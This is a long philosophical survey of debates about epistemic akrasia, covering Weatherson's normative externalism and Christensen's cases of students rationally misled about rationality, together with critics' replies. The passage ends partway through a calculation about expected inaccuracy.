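Frances used to believe that lying is right when it stops someone from doing something seriously immoral. At university, brilliant Kantian professors convinced her that lying is always wrong, and she can see that their arguments are much better than hers. A man with an axe comes to her door, says he plans to kill her flatmate and asks where the flatmate is. The flatmate is under a desk just behind her. If she says he is at the police station across the road, the man will go there and the police will arrest him. Any other answer, or none, would put her flatmate in great danger.

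The example comes from *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, in which Weatherson (2009) stipulates that Frances was right about lying before she went to university. She should therefore lie, but Weatherson thinks she should also believe that lying would be wrong, because experts have told her so and she can't answer their arguments.

On Titelbaum's view, Nina could not rationally accept her teacher's false claim about what rationality requires. Weatherson thinks people can rationally accept such claims when their evidence supports them, but denies that accepting them changes what else they should do or believe. His general view, normative externalism, is that we should judge people's actions and beliefs by the correct standards, not by the standards they accept or have reason to accept (Weatherson 2019). His opponents, normative internalists, think it matters most that people live up to their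 own standards, or to the ones it is rational for them to accept.

### Whose standards?

Weatherson rejects the rule that everyone should follow their own standards, although it avoids judging people by standards they have never accepted, which can seem unfair. He objects that the rule gives credit to fanatics. His main example, as Russell (2020) explains in his review of *Normative Externalism*, is Robespierre, who followed his own standards when he sent crowds of people to the guillotine during the French Revolution. Field (2020), in her review *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes the line that one should follow good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own".

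An internalist can say instead that people should follow the standards it is rational for them to accept. Weatherson answers with an invented case. Pranksters threaten to play a trick on 101 people unless Antoine plays it on one of those people himself, and he concludes that the pranksters should die. If a standard is rational for Antoine whenever it fits his other beliefs and intuitions, the revised rule may well favour killing them. If it is rational only when his evidence supports it, whether or not he can see this, the internalist is judging Antoine by a standard he may not accept, and has become an externalist about evidence.

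Internalism also faces a regress. "Follow your own standards" is itself a standard, and people can reject it. Suppose Frances's professors convince her that she must obey the moral law whatever her own standards are. If the internalist's rule still applies to her, then at least one standard applies to people who reject it, and the internalist has to explain why the true standard about lying can't do so too. If the rule doesn't apply to her, the internalist needs a further rule about which rules to follow, and she could reject that as well. Weatherson also considers people who break both the correct principles and their own, while believing that they follow the principles they think they have. If every kind of ignorance deserved the same allowance, these people would deserve some credit too, but he finds nothing plausible to say in their favour.

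Russell thinks that Antoine's case leaves out a middle position, on which a person should do the best she can with the evidence she has and should have. Robespierre fails this test because he ignored the evidence in front of him, and Antoine probably fails it because he didn't think hard enough. The position is attractive as an account of blame, which is mainly how Russell uses it. It is less helpful to an internalist about right action, because what evidence a person *should* have doesn't depend on what she thinks she should have.

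### Doubts about facts and doubts about right and wrong

Internalists also argue from the way uncertainty affects what people should do. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and finds an unmarked bottle. It probably contains sweetener, but there is a small chance that it contains arsenic, so she should leave it out. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She is almost sure that eating steak is permissible, and certain that eating tofu is. Perhaps she should likewise avoid the steak, because there is a small chance that eating it is wrong.

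Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies this, though he admits that his view isn't intuitive. He first attacks the simplest principle that would support the comparison, which says that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of this principle and 95% confident that eating steak is permissible. Eating steak might then be wrong, so the principle implies that it *is* wrong. Since she can work this out, she should be certain that it is wrong. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to be certain one way or the other about eating meat, which is absurd for such a hard question. More careful principles escape this argument, so Weatherson turns to people's motives.

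Carla leaves out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. But Martha, if she is right about cows, would order the tofu only to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrong turns out to be. Weatherson, following the philosopher Michael Smith, regards this motive as a kind of fetish, since a good person rescues a drowning child out of concern for the child.

He also compares how people should feel after acting on a mistaken belief. Hannah takes her spouse to a nice restaurant, but the food is bad that day and makes her spouse very ill. She should feel sorry for her spouse but has no reason to reproach herself. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, because he sincerely holds the sexist views of his time. Once he sees his mistake, he should feel guilty and ashamed.

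This difference is real, but it may not depend on whether the mistake was moral or factual. Hannibal knew his daughter and could have noticed that she deserved the same chance as her brother, whereas Hannah had no warning about the food. A better test would involve someone who made a moral mistake after carefully considering strong but misleading evidence. If Frances told the axeman the truth and later saw that her professors were wrong, it is much less obvious that she should feel as guilty as Hannibal.

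### From lying to believing

Aki is Weatherson's counterpart to Frances in the theory of knowledge. Arguments that seem sound to her have convinced her that nobody should believe anything on testimony. This theory is false. A friend tells her that the Detroit Tigers won their baseball game last night. The Tigers were playing a stronger team, so without her friend's word she should think they lost. But she can't bring herself to follow her theory, and she believes they won.

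Russell reports that Weatherson calls her "a paragon of rationality" for this. He thinks she should believe both that the Tigers won and that it is irrational for her to believe it. He compares her to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while thinking that this is wrong. Aki's theory is a form of scepticism, and many people go on trusting their friends after meeting a sceptical argument they can't answer. Shatz (2021), in *Skepticism, Revisionary Metaphysics, and Why Epistemic Akrasia May Be Good for You*, complains that critics of akrasia have mostly neglected its role in large questions like scepticism and concentrated on mundane examples.

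The step from Frances to Aki rests on an analogy between action and belief. One might object that people choose their actions but not their beliefs, so different standards might apply. Weatherson replies that this difference would support his view. We judge a digestive system by how well it digests food, not by whether it fits the person's opinions about digestion. If beliefs are as involuntary as digestion, we should care more about whether they respond properly to the world and less about whether they fit the believer's theory of rationality.

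Weatherson concedes that another difference between the cases slightly weakens his argument. When he says that Frances should lie but should believe that lying is wrong, the first "should" is moral and the second is about evidence, whereas the same kind of standard applies to both of Aki's beliefs. This difference seems more serious than he allows. Morality can require one thing of Frances and evidence another without either standard being inconsistent, but in Aki's case it must be rational both to hold a belief and to think that belief irrational. Evidentialism does imply this if misleading arguments can support Aki's theory, but then the conclusion rests on evidentialism, and the comparison with Frances only makes it seem less strange.

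Weatherson also answers Richard Feldman, who relies on the familiar point that a belief of the form "T, but my overall evidence does not support T" can't be both true and reasonable. Weatherson accepts this but asks why it matters. In his cases the second half of the belief is false, though well supported. If a belief must be knowledge to be justified, then Aki isn't justified in believing the whole sentence, and Weatherson doesn't claim that she is. If false beliefs can be justified, it is unclear why this one can't be. Feldman needs the intermediate position that a justified belief may be false but must be something the person *could* know, and Weatherson sees no reason to hold it.

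### Tired doctors

According to the book's version of evidentialism, Change Evidentialism, someone with a rational attitude towards p need not change it unless her evidence for or against p changes. Conciliatory philosophers might accept this principle as worded, so the dispute is over which new information counts as evidence about p.

In one of Weatherson's cases, Milica has good reason to trust Danail, who tells her he saw a friend of theirs at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very unreliable at handling testimony. Weatherson thinks she should keep believing Danail. Learning about the drug gives her no reason to think their friend was somewhere else or that Danail is a poor witness.

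Russell considers this a clear counterexample to Change Evidentialism, and one is enough to refute it. Milica receives good information, but she can't trust the conclusions she draws from it, and this should worry her as much as learning that Danail was lying. If people on the drug often end up believing the opposite of what they heard, her belief about the mall is a poor guide to where her friend was. Weatherson can reply that *her* belief is a good guide because the drug hasn't in fact affected her reasoning, but she would think the same if it had.

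Another apparent counterexample is the tired medical resident. In the version Weatherson discusses in his 2009 paper, she has been awake for 36 hours and has correctly concluded that the right dose of a drug is 100 micrograms. Weatherson argues that she should keep this belief but shouldn't act on it yet. A doctor has a duty to do no harm, and may have to know not only that a dose is right but also that she knows it. So the fact that the resident should ask a colleague to check doesn't show that she should lose confidence.

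Weatherson (2019) connects tiredness with abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Presumably, a diagnosis rests partly on the doctor's failure to think of another explanation of the symptoms. This failure is good evidence for the diagnosis if she is alert but poor evidence if she is exhausted, since tired people overlook things. Learning that she is tired therefore weakens her evidence about the patient in the ordinary way, and she should lose confidence without any special kind of defeat.

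This works well for diagnosis but less well for calculation. Someone who correctly multiplies a patient's weight by a dose per kilogram isn't relying on her failure to think of alternatives, because the figures settle the answer. Christensen's resident calculated a dosage in this way, and Aisha the pilot calculated her fuel. A defender of Weatherson could look for something that tiredness weakens in these cases too, such as a person's memory of having checked each step. But if the figures remain part of her evidence, they still support the right answer as strongly as before.

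Weatherson also presents a case as a problem for his opponents. Helen, a doctor, has been on duty for 12 hours, and she knows that doctors this far into a shift are usually too cautious. She does not have this tendency, but she has no reason to think she is an exception. She concludes that a patient probably needs 100 micrograms of a drug, though on some realistic explanations of his symptoms it would harm him, and further tests would rule these explanations out. If evidence about one's own reasoning always called for a correction, it seems that Helen should become more confident and prescribe the drug without testing. Weatherson calls this a horrible breach of good medical practice.

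It would be, but the case shows less than he needs. Suppose Helen is 0.8 confident in the treatment and raises this to 0.85 to allow for her supposed caution. She should still order the tests, because a 15% chance of harming the patient is far too high. Weatherson warned against inferring what the exhausted resident should believe from what she should do, and that applies to Helen too.

### Setting the evidence aside

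Weatherson thinks the conciliatory advice to set aside, or "bracket", one's original evidence depends on a mistaken principle he calls Judgments Screen Evidence. One fact screens off another when it makes the other irrelevant. For example, a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence against her because they show that she was there. Once detectives know she was there at the time of the crime, the fingerprints add nothing to the case against her. According to the principle, a person's judgment likewise makes the evidence behind it irrelevant to her, and she should instead treat the fact that she made the judgment as her evidence.

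The principle prevents double counting. Greg, for instance, shouldn't count both the figures on his restaurant bill and his own answer of £54 as evidence, since he got the answer from the figures. But he could also avoid double counting by ignoring his answer and keeping the figures. Weatherson defends this alternative, on which the reasons behind a judgment screen off the judgment.

The choice matters for disagreement. Since Greg and Ben are equally reliable, their answers cancel out. But Greg also has the figures, which support £54. Weatherson concludes that someone in Greg's position has no reason to be equally confident in both answers unless his judgment screens off the figures.

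Weatherson thinks the principle leads to a regress. Once a woman's judgment has replaced her evidence, she makes a new judgment based on the first. The new judgment should then replace the first, a third should replace the second, and so on, until she has no evidence left. There are two ways to try to stop the regress.

- One could say that a rational judgment is always stable, so that noticing it gives the person no reason to change it. Weatherson replies with a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When his credence is x, the credence he should have on that basis is x + sin(2πx)/50. If he starts at 0.75, he should move to 0.73. But he is also overconfident at 0.73, so he should move to 0.71, then to 0.69, and eventually towards 0.5. His only stable credences are 0, 0.5 and 1, although he may know that the home team is much stronger and will probably, but not certainly,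 win.
- One could say that the first judgment replaces the evidence but that later ones replace nothing. Weatherson asks why the process should stop there and not one step earlier, with the evidence itself. Suppose a woman knows that there are two apples and two oranges in a basket, that she has made mistakes with simple sums, and that she greatly overestimates how often she makes them. It seems arbitrary to correct for her poor arithmetic but not for her excessive self-doubt. He thinks she should simply believe that there are four pieces of fruit.

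The second answer overlooks the possibility that the fan's formula describes how his *first* opinions compare with the results of games. Similarly, a scientist who finds that a thermometer reads two degrees too high subtracts two degrees once, and doesn't treat the corrected figure as a new reading. If the fan also had a record of how accurate his corrected opinions were, he could use that, and he would stop when he had no further record to use. This is a reason to stop somewhere other than at the evidence.

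Some conciliatory philosophers don't need the principle either. Under Sliwa and Horowitz's Evidential Calibration, what the evidence actually favours still affects what a person should believe. Christensen also refuses to treat someone's direct assessment of an argument as mere evidence about its validity, because the argument's content would then be irrelevant. Russell makes a similar point on behalf of internalists, who can say that the news about Milica's drug undermines her trust in her conclusion without removing Danail's testimony from her evidence.

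Weatherson advises people who disagree to pool their reasons instead of averaging their conclusions. If two detectives disagree, each should ask why the other reached a different view and whether the other has relevant information she lacks. Russell broadly agrees. Pooling reasons often leads to compromise, but it does little to help Greg and Ben, who have the same bill in front of them and no further reasons to share.

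### Principles that link the two levels

Change Evidentialism conflicts with what Weatherson calls level-crossing principles, according to which there is a necessary connection between a belief being proper and it being proper to believe that the belief is proper. Some are very demanding, such as the principle that nobody is justified in drawing a conclusion unless she is justified in believing that her evidence supports it. This seems right for a kitchen scale, since a cook who has no idea whether her scale works shouldn't rely on it.

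But it can't be right about every inference. If a person needed a justified belief that an inference was good before she could make it, she would have to infer from that belief that she could go ahead, and that inference would need another justified belief, and so on. Weatherson takes this argument from Lewis Carroll and concludes that some basic inferences, such as the one from "it is not the case that it isn't raining" to "it is raining", need no prior support. A student may still be justified in making this inference even if lectures by a talented logician, who wrongly rejects it, leave her unsure whether it is good. In this paper, though, he allows that stronger evidence against a basic inference could make it unjustified.

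An enkratic requirement is less demanding because it doesn't call for any such supporting belief. The book's chapter on akrasia distinguishes three ways of making this idea precise and rejects three level-crossing principles. Weatherson's one systematic reason is that evidence isn't *luminous*. Evidence is luminous, in Timothy Williamson's sense, if anyone who has it can always know that she has it. Rosa's evidence about the dart isn't luminous, so she can be justified in her belief without being justified in thinking that she is, even though no teacher has misled her.

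Weatherson argues that such cases already make plausible every kind of akrasia that normative externalism permits. Every argument against akrasia would, if it worked, also show that evidence is luminous. This is a strong reply to people who accept the usual description of Rosa but think akrasia is always irrational. It has no force against Smithies, who thinks people always have access to facts about their own justification. Someone could also accept Rosa's akrasia but reject Aki's. Horowitz's distinction between kinds of evidence was meant to allow this, but Weatherson criticises how she draws it.

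Rejecting level-crossing principles seems to permit the kind of circular reasoning Sam used to conclude, from ten thefts he had never checked, that he was a good detective. Weatherson spends a chapter separating the different things people mean by circular reasoning and arguing that each is either harmless or not permitted by his view.

### Where he parts from Lasonen-Aarnio

Lasonen-Aarnio agrees with Weatherson that people should follow their evidence even when this makes them akratic. But she thinks akrasia is still a fault of another kind, because it shows a bad disposition. Weatherson disagrees. In a passage that Russell quotes, he says that thinking one's own belief irrational does not count "in any way" against the belief or the person who holds it.

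Weatherson distinguishes the rationality of a belief from the wisdom of the believer, so he could agree that someone who constantly ignores good advice is unwise. But the fault would then be ignoring good advice, and akrasia would be at most a sign of that fault. Aki's disposition to trust her friends is good, but according to her theory she should get rid of it.

Weatherson and Lasonen-Aarnio may also differ over defeat, which Lasonen-Aarnio allows in some cases. Weatherson seems to allow it only when information about one's reasoning is also evidence about the question itself, as it may be for a tired doctor making a diagnosis.

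### How extreme is the view?

Weatherson describes his position as "fairly extreme", and Russell agrees. Russell can accept that following whatever standards one happens to hold is not good in itself, but he finds this much harder to believe about standards that it is *rational* to hold. In an example from Gideon Rosen, a virus makes Bonnie unable to see that other people's interests give her reasons to act, and she steals a cab from a family who have waited a long time in the rain. Russell thinks she is blameless, though Weatherson seems to disagree.

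As Russell notes, stealing the cab may still have been wrong even if he is right about Bonnie. He allows that normative externalism might be true of wrongness but not of blame. This would be a substantial concession for Weatherson, who thinks that wrongdoing always deserves some blame, but it would not affect Frances's case. Field says something similar about belief when he claims that the student who accepts a contradiction breaks a requirement of rationality without deserving criticism for it.

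Russell also complains that the view offers no guidance. Zania has to decide whether to play a trick on Vicky to save 100 other people from it. Weatherson says she should do it if the moral theory that favours it is true, and shouldn't if the theory that forbids it is true. This doesn't help someone who doesn't know which theory is true. But Russell admits that "do the best you can" may not be much more helpful, and advice to follow one's own standards is equally useless to someone trying to work out what her standards should be.

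Christensen thinks Weatherson may concede too much in saying that akratic people may be rational but will say or do things that an ideal agent would not. If an ideal agent knows everything, this is trivially true, since a rational akratic is always wrong about what rationality requires of her. But an ideal agent might be someone who responds to her evidence, and is disposed to respond to it, in the best possible way. Such a person will have false beliefs when her evidence is misleading, and Christensen sees no reason why some of these could not be about rationality.

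He adds that even if every false belief about rationality is a flaw, becoming akratic doesn't create another one. Aki's theory of testimony is just as mistaken before her friend mentions the Tigers as afterwards, and she wouldn't improve matters by deciding that they lost. Weatherson's remark may still fit Aki. She keeps her belief about the game because she can't bring herself to give it up, and an ideal agent presumably wouldn't need that weakness to believe what her evidence supports.

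## The drugged logician and the student who rejects induction: Christensen's cases

Rational akrasia would be easier to accept in someone who, unlike Aki, saw no need to give up her belief. In his 2022 paper, Christensen describes two such people, Berto and Chitra, and contrasts them with Anya, the exhausted medical resident who stays confident of her dosage although she thinks her confidence is irrational.

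### Berto and the logic problems

Berto, a philosophy student, is helping to test a new recreational drug. People who take it feel clear-headed but almost always misjudge moderately complicated logical arguments, taking valid ones for invalid and vice versa. (In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are.) Berto took the drug unknowingly in earlier trials and has cringed at videos of himself confidently giving wrong answers. Today the experimenters hand him pills and show him an argument, which is in fact valid. The pills are placebos and he reasons correctly, but he has no reason to suspect either.

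The argument seems valid to Berto. If people on the drug get 95% of such arguments wrong, then given what he knows, he should be 0.95 confident that the argument is invalid. Many conciliatory philosophers would agree so far. Berto becomes akratic when he asks whether this confidence is rational.

Berto has learned and rationally accepts a theory of rationality on which the most rational response to an argument is to judge it correctly and then adjust for any evidence about one's own reliability. Sliwa and Horowitz's Evidential Calibration is one such theory. Someone with Berto's record would adjust by reversing the judgment.

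| The argument is | Rational credence that it is invalid | Berto's credence that this is his situation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Invalid | 0.05 | 0.95 |

He can now reason as follows.

1. The argument seems valid to me, and arguments that seem valid to people on this drug are nearly always invalid. So it is probably invalid.
2. If it is invalid, the correct first judgment is that it is invalid. Someone with my record should reverse that judgment and end up confident that the argument is valid.
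3. So it is probably irrational for me to be confident that it is invalid.

Berto ends up 0.95 confident that the argument is invalid and 0.95 confident that this confidence is irrational. By his theory, he is right to have both attitudes, because he judged the argument correctly before reversing his judgment.

The second step looks perverse because it recommends a wrong answer, but if Berto really is on the drug, he must have made a logical mistake, corrected for it, and so arrived at the truth. In an earlier paper with a similar case, Christensen credits Thomas Kelly with the point that correcting an irrational opinion in this way doesn't make it rational. Berto thinks he is in this position, so he thinks his belief is true but irrational.

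Changing his mind about the argument wouldn't free him from akrasia. If he decided that it was valid, his theory would imply that he ought to think it invalid. Settling on a credence of 0.5 wouldn't help either, because he knows that the rational credence is either 0.05 or 0.95.

A critic might reject the theory in favour of a simpler rule, that a person's confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable he expects to be, even if he has misread the evidence. Berto's confidence would then be rational, and he could recognise this if he accepted the rule. But if the simpler rule is true and good teachers have convinced Berto of the rejected theory, it would still be rational for him to think the argument invalid, and apparently also to think that this belief is irrational. To avoid this result, the critic has to deny that Berto can rationally accept a false theory of rationality.

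In a 2023 reply, *Christensen on ideal rationality*, Schwarz raises a different doubt. An ideally rational person is certain of every logical truth simply because her credences obey the laws of probability. She doesn't arrive at this certainty by reasoning, so evidence that she reasons badly is irrelevant to it. Any evidence also entails every logical truth, and it is hard to see how evidence could count against something it entails. Christensen holds that even an ideal reasoner can't be certain that her mind is working properly, because that is a fact about the world that she couldn't learn by reflection alone.

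Christensen seems to have in mind an ideal person who thinks problems through without error, and Schwarz one who never needs to think them through. But Schwarz is inclined to agree that ordinary people should lose confidence when they learn that their reasoning is unreliable, so this objection does not rule out that an ordinary Berto could be rationally akratic.

### Chitra's sandwich

Chitra is a student whose epistemology teachers all accept Deductive Purism, the theory that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. This rules out inductive reasoning, which draws conclusions about new cases from past ones. According to the theory, the fact that bread has always nourished people does not make it rational to expect the next slice to do so. The teachers grant that inductive beliefs are generally accurate, but think a rational belief also needs the right kind of reasons.

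The theory is false, but Chitra's teachers are recognised experts who argue skilfully and have an answer to every objection. They have also given her the impression that opposition to the theory is outdated. Christensen thinks she is therefore rational to believe them.

At lunch Chitra wonders whether her sandwich will nourish her or poison her. Her favourite professor, who is eating one himself, tells her not to be silly. He says nobody denied that inductive beliefs were accurate, only that they were rational. So Chitra remains highly confident that the sandwich will nourish her, and is also confident that it is irrational for her to think so.

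In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen tells an earlier version of the story and reports a comment by David Alexander. The student accepts Deductive Purism on the word of experts, which is not deductive support, so believing the theory is irrational by its own standard. Christensen accepts this consequence. From the student's point of view, the belief's irrationality is no sign that Deductive Purism is false, just as it is no sign that the sandwich is poisonous.

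### When irrationality is a sign of error

If a colleague asked Anya how she could trust a dosage while admitting that her confidence in it was irrational, she would have no good answer. She thinks her confidence is irrational because tired people miscalculate, and miscalculated dosages are usually wrong. Chitra, by contrast, can answer that inductive beliefs tend to be true whether or not they are rational, and Berto that corrected judgments are usually true even though they start from a mistake.

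Building on Horowitz, Christensen holds that akrasia is irrational when a belief's supposed irrationality is a sign that it is inaccurate. Akrasia is harmless when the person has good reason to think that rational beliefs are no more likely to be accurate in her situation. People usually have good reason to think that rational beliefs are more accurate, which explains why akrasia seems suspicious.

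The person must be able to see the gap between rationality and accuracy. Theo, in Christensen's earlier paper, tosses a fair coin ten times, gets ten heads, and reasonably concludes that it is biased. His evidence has misled him, but he isn't akratic because he has no reason to suspect this. Berto has the kind of evidence that predictably misleads anyone who responds to it perfectly, and he can see this from his theory.

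This explanation answers Littlejohn's complaint that akratic people make no sense even to themselves. Littlejohn also argues that someone who wrongly thinks rationality requires a belief shows the same incompetence as someone who holds that belief. This fits a conspiracy theorist who considers himself perfectly rational. But Chitra accepts Deductive Purism because she trusts experts, whereas if she were afraid of her sandwich, she would be ignoring overwhelming evidence about bread. Christensen sees no shared incompetence here, and perhaps no incompetence at all.

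Christensen allows that some imperfection may remain, since Berto disbelieves a logical truth and Chitra could perhaps discover by reflection that her teachers are wrong. But he doesn't think this counts against their akrasia. Similarly, an apology is fitting only from someone who has done wrong, but that doesn't make it wrong to apologise.

### Chitra and Simple Trust

Christensen argues that Chitra violates both Dorst's principle and Elga's. Suppose that she is 0.95 confident that her sandwich will nourish her, and 0.8 confident that the rational credence in this is at most 0.7. By the limit that follows from Simple Trust, her own credence should be no higher than:

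0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

To obey the principle while still believing her teachers, she would have to think there is almost a one in four chance that her sandwich won't nourish her. If she instead stayed 0.95 confident that it will, she could have a credence of at most 1/6 that the rational credence is 0.7 or lower, because 1/6 × 0.7 + 5/6 × 1 = 0.95. In effect, she would have to reject most of what she has learned about rationality.

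Chitra also violates Elga's New Rational Reflection, which Rosa satisfied. The principle requires Chitra, on the supposition that the credences recommended by Deductive Purism are rational, to be as confident of any claim as someone who had those credences and learned that they were rational. On that supposition, Chitra is still confident that the sandwich will nourish her. But someone who had those credences would not become confident of this by learning that they were rational, since that provides no deductive evidence about bread.

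Berto seems to satisfy Elga's principle but violates Simple Trust, much as Rosa did. His theory implies that the argument is invalid if the rational credence in its validity is at least 0.95. On that supposition, he should therefore be certain that the argument is invalid, but Simple Trust requires him to be at least 0.95 confident that it is valid.

Christensen thinks such principles were bound to fail because they allow that people can be rationally mistaken about what is rational, yet require them always to treat the rational credences as an expert's opinion, likely to be accurate. On his view, these ideas conflict because people can also be rationally mistaken about whether the rational credences deserve this trust.

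### Losing bets and worthless evidence

Dorst objects to any view on which people can rationally expect the rational credence to point away from the truth. He asks why anyone should conform to their evidence if it does. Christensen answers that conforming to one's evidence is different from adopting the beliefs one *thinks* it supports. Berto conforms to his evidence by believing that the argument is invalid, although he thinks he is failing to do so. This answer is consistent, but it leaves Berto unable to see any reason to care whether his beliefs are rational.

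Dorst also argues that such views make rational people expect to lose money. Suppose Berto can bet £10 at even odds on whether the argument is valid. He thinks that the rational belief is that it is valid, but if he bets on that, he can expect to lose £9 on average:

0.05 × £10 − 0.95 × £10 = −£9

Christensen replies that rationality doesn't require this bet. Berto's actual credence is the rational one, so he should bet that the argument is invalid, and he expects to win £9 on average. He will lose, because the argument is valid, but he could not have foreseen this. Arguments that use sure losses to show irrationality concern losses a person can foresee when betting on the credences that are actually rational.

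The last objection is that evidence seems worthless if it predictably points the wrong way. Christensen imagines that Berto can win a prize by saying correctly whether an argument is valid, and that he may look at the argument before he answers. Given the earlier figures, and assuming that half of such arguments are valid, Berto would estimate his chances of winning as follows.

| What Berto does | Chance of winning |
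|---|---|
| Guesses without looking | 0.50 |
| Looks, then gives the answer he believes to be true | 0.95 |
| Looks, then gives the answer he thinks it would be rational to believe | 0.05 |

So he should look at the evidence and then say the opposite of what seems right. The evidence would be worthless to him only if he had to give the answer he thought rational.

This shows that Berto can make good use of what he sees. Dorst also wants people to be willing to let the rational credences determine their decisions. Berto would refuse, for the same reason as Rosa. Anyone who thinks rationality must be a guide in this sense will still find Berto's theory unacceptable.

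### Are they disposed to go wrong?

Christensen answers Lasonen-Aarnio's charge that akratic people have bad dispositions by imagining what Berto and Chitra would do in other situations. Suppose Chitra goes to medical school and calculates a dosage after a sleepless night. She has no theory on which a tired person's irrational dosages are accurate, so she will lose confidence in her answer, as Anya should have. Or suppose Berto thinks that one job candidate, Darren, is slightly better than another, Dora, and then learns that he probably underrates women. He took evidence of his own unreliability seriously in the drug trial, so there is no reason to think he would ignore it here.

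The reply works well for Chitra. When she keeps an inductive belief that she considers irrational, the belief is in fact rational, so her disposition leads to beliefs that match her evidence, which is Lasonen-Aarnio's standard of success. If a teacher persuaded Chitra that tired doctors' dosages are irrational but accurate, she might trust a dangerous dosage, but that would be an ordinary mistake about how often tired doctors are right, and she could make it without being akratic.

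Berto is a harder case. In most situations like his, the pills would be real, so he would misjudge the argument, reverse his judgment, and end up with a belief that was accurate but irrational by his theory. He would correctly think it irrational and keep it anyway. By Lasonen-Aarnio's standard, his disposition would therefore fail nearly every time. Christensen defends it because it leads to more accurate beliefs than ignoring the drug would.

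So whether Berto's disposition is good depends on whether good dispositions produce rational beliefs or accurate ones. It would be strange to criticise him for not preferring answers that are usually wrong. But Lasonen-Aarnio could say that he is in an unfortunate situation where nobody can do well by every standard.

### May Chitra believe her teachers?

It is more plausible for a defender of the enkratic requirement to deny that Chitra may rationally believe Deductive Purism than to say that she should fear her lunch. Titelbaum would say that she has justification, available by reflection, for rejecting the theory, and that no testimony can outweigh it. Christensen answers that reflection can go wrong like any other thinking, and that people can get evidence that theirs has. If evidence of hypoxia can undermine a pilot's confidence in a correct calculation, expert disagreement can do the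 same to a student's confidence in a correct view of induction.

A simpler complaint is that Deductive Purism is too silly for anyone to believe rationally. Christensen admits that it is "a bit of a cartoon" but points to theories that respected philosophers defend. Some of these philosophers hold that practical benefits or moral considerations affect whether a belief is rational. Others hold that statistics alone can never justify an outright belief, however probable the statistics make it. Each of these theories separates rationality from accuracy to some degree. If any of them is false but a student could rationally accept it, it could replace Deductive Purism in the example.

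Christensen thinks that Chitra's teachers have a real disagreement with other philosophers and haven't merely changed the meaning of "rational". He agrees that someone who called beliefs rational when they could be expressed in Portuguese palindromes would be changing the subject. One may also doubt that Chitra is really akratic if calling a belief irrational normally expresses some disapproval, since she feels none towards her belief about the sandwich. Discussing a similar student, Christensen replies that the student could feel some distress in the story without the student's beliefs being any less rational.

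Grajner and Schmidt apply their account of basing a belief on evidence to the sandwich case. On their account, if the student properly bases her expectation on past sandwiches, she believes that they support it. But she also believes her teachers, who say that past sandwiches don't support it, so she contradicts herself. Although her teachers call induction accurate, Grajner and Schmidt doubt that this matters.

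The meaning of "supports" seems to matter here. Chitra can appreciate the force of her evidence by believing that past sandwiches make it *likely* that this one will nourish her. Her teachers agree that they do, but deny that this makes her belief rational. If "supports" means "makes likely", she has never accepted that her evidence fails to support her belief. If it means "makes rational", she can base her belief on past sandwiches without thinking that they make it rational.

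Luzon argues in *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions* that akrasia is never permissible, whatever one's evidence. Here is the argument applied to the sentence "My sandwich will nourish me, but it is irrational for me to believe that".

1. If it is rational for Chitra to believe the whole sentence, it is rational for her to believe its first half.
2. In that case its second half is false, and so the whole sentence is false.
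3. The sentence is therefore rational for her to believe only if it is false, and she can easily work this out.
4. Nobody ought to believe something that she can easily see is rational to believe only if it is false.

Weatherson asked why it should matter that such a belief can't be both true and reasonable. Luzon answers that rationality is valuable because it guides people towards the truth. It can sometimes mislead them, but it would be a bad guide if it recommended a claim when it could recommend only a falsehood. Luzon compares such a guide to a murder witness who knows that whatever he says will be false.

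The usual reply, that Chitra could hold the two beliefs separately without believing the whole sentence, doesn't help her much. Her credences of 0.95 and 0.8 commit her to a credence of at least 0.75 in the conjunction that the sandwich will nourish her and that the rational credence in this is at most 0.7.

The argument is most damaging to Berto's theory, on which rational credences are actually misleading in predictable situations. Chitra's case requires only that she *believe* there is a gap between rationality and accuracy. Luzon concludes that Chitra's evidence can't support both of her beliefs and, since it clearly supports the one about the sandwich, that it doesn't support the one about rationality. But trustworthy experts can give people good reason to believe false theories about most subjects. The only explanation offered for why they can't do so about rationality is that rationality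 would otherwise be a poor guide to the truth, and Christensen accepts that it sometimes is.

### A pragmatist with an imaginary friend

Sinhababu's *Rational epistemic akrasia for the ambivalent pragmatist* describes a case similar to Chitra's. Nevia is lonely and has an imaginary friend, Alexius, who she is certain doesn't exist. But as a pragmatist, she thinks that beliefs are justified if they help satisfy one's desires, and believing in Alexius would end her loneliness. She therefore thinks that she ought to believe in him and that her belief that he doesn't exist is unjustified.

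Sinhababu thinks that pragmatism is false but that Nevia can rationally accept it, partly on the basis of an argument with two premises: that some practical attitudes are justified by helping to satisfy desires, and that all practical attitudes and beliefs are justified in the same way.

An evidentialist who thinks a belief is unjustified can infer that it is probably untrue, and so revise it. Nevia can infer only that her disbelief in Alexius doesn't serve her desires, which is no evidence that he exists. She might come to believe in him by joining an online group for people with imaginary friends, but that would be an irrational way to escape akrasia. Sinhababu concludes that her state isn't irrational, since no rational inference would get her out of it.

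This conclusion is a little quick, because a defender of the enkratic requirement could say that the combination is irrational even if no inference leads out of it. Nevia also considers herself irrational for being unable to believe in Alexius, so she resembles Aki more than Chitra. But her case supports Christensen's explanation, because her reason for thinking her belief unjustified is irrelevant to whether it is true.

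### Akrasia without thoughts about accuracy

In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen revises that explanation so that it no longer depends on the akratic person's own views about accuracy.

His example is Armod, a beginner in philosophy who is 0.95 confident of an answer to a puzzle in decision theory. Armod learns that many experts disagree and sensibly lowers his confidence to 0.75. Some older students then persuade him that rational people trust their own judgment and ignore evidence of their fallibility. He now thinks his credence of 0.75 is irrational but keeps it.

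The 2022 explanation suggests that he should defend this credence as the more accurate one. But the same students have also convinced him that the inaccuracy of a credence is simply its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Since he is 0.75 confident in the answer, he should expect these inaccuracies:

For a credence of 0.75: 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

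For a credence of 0.95: 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275

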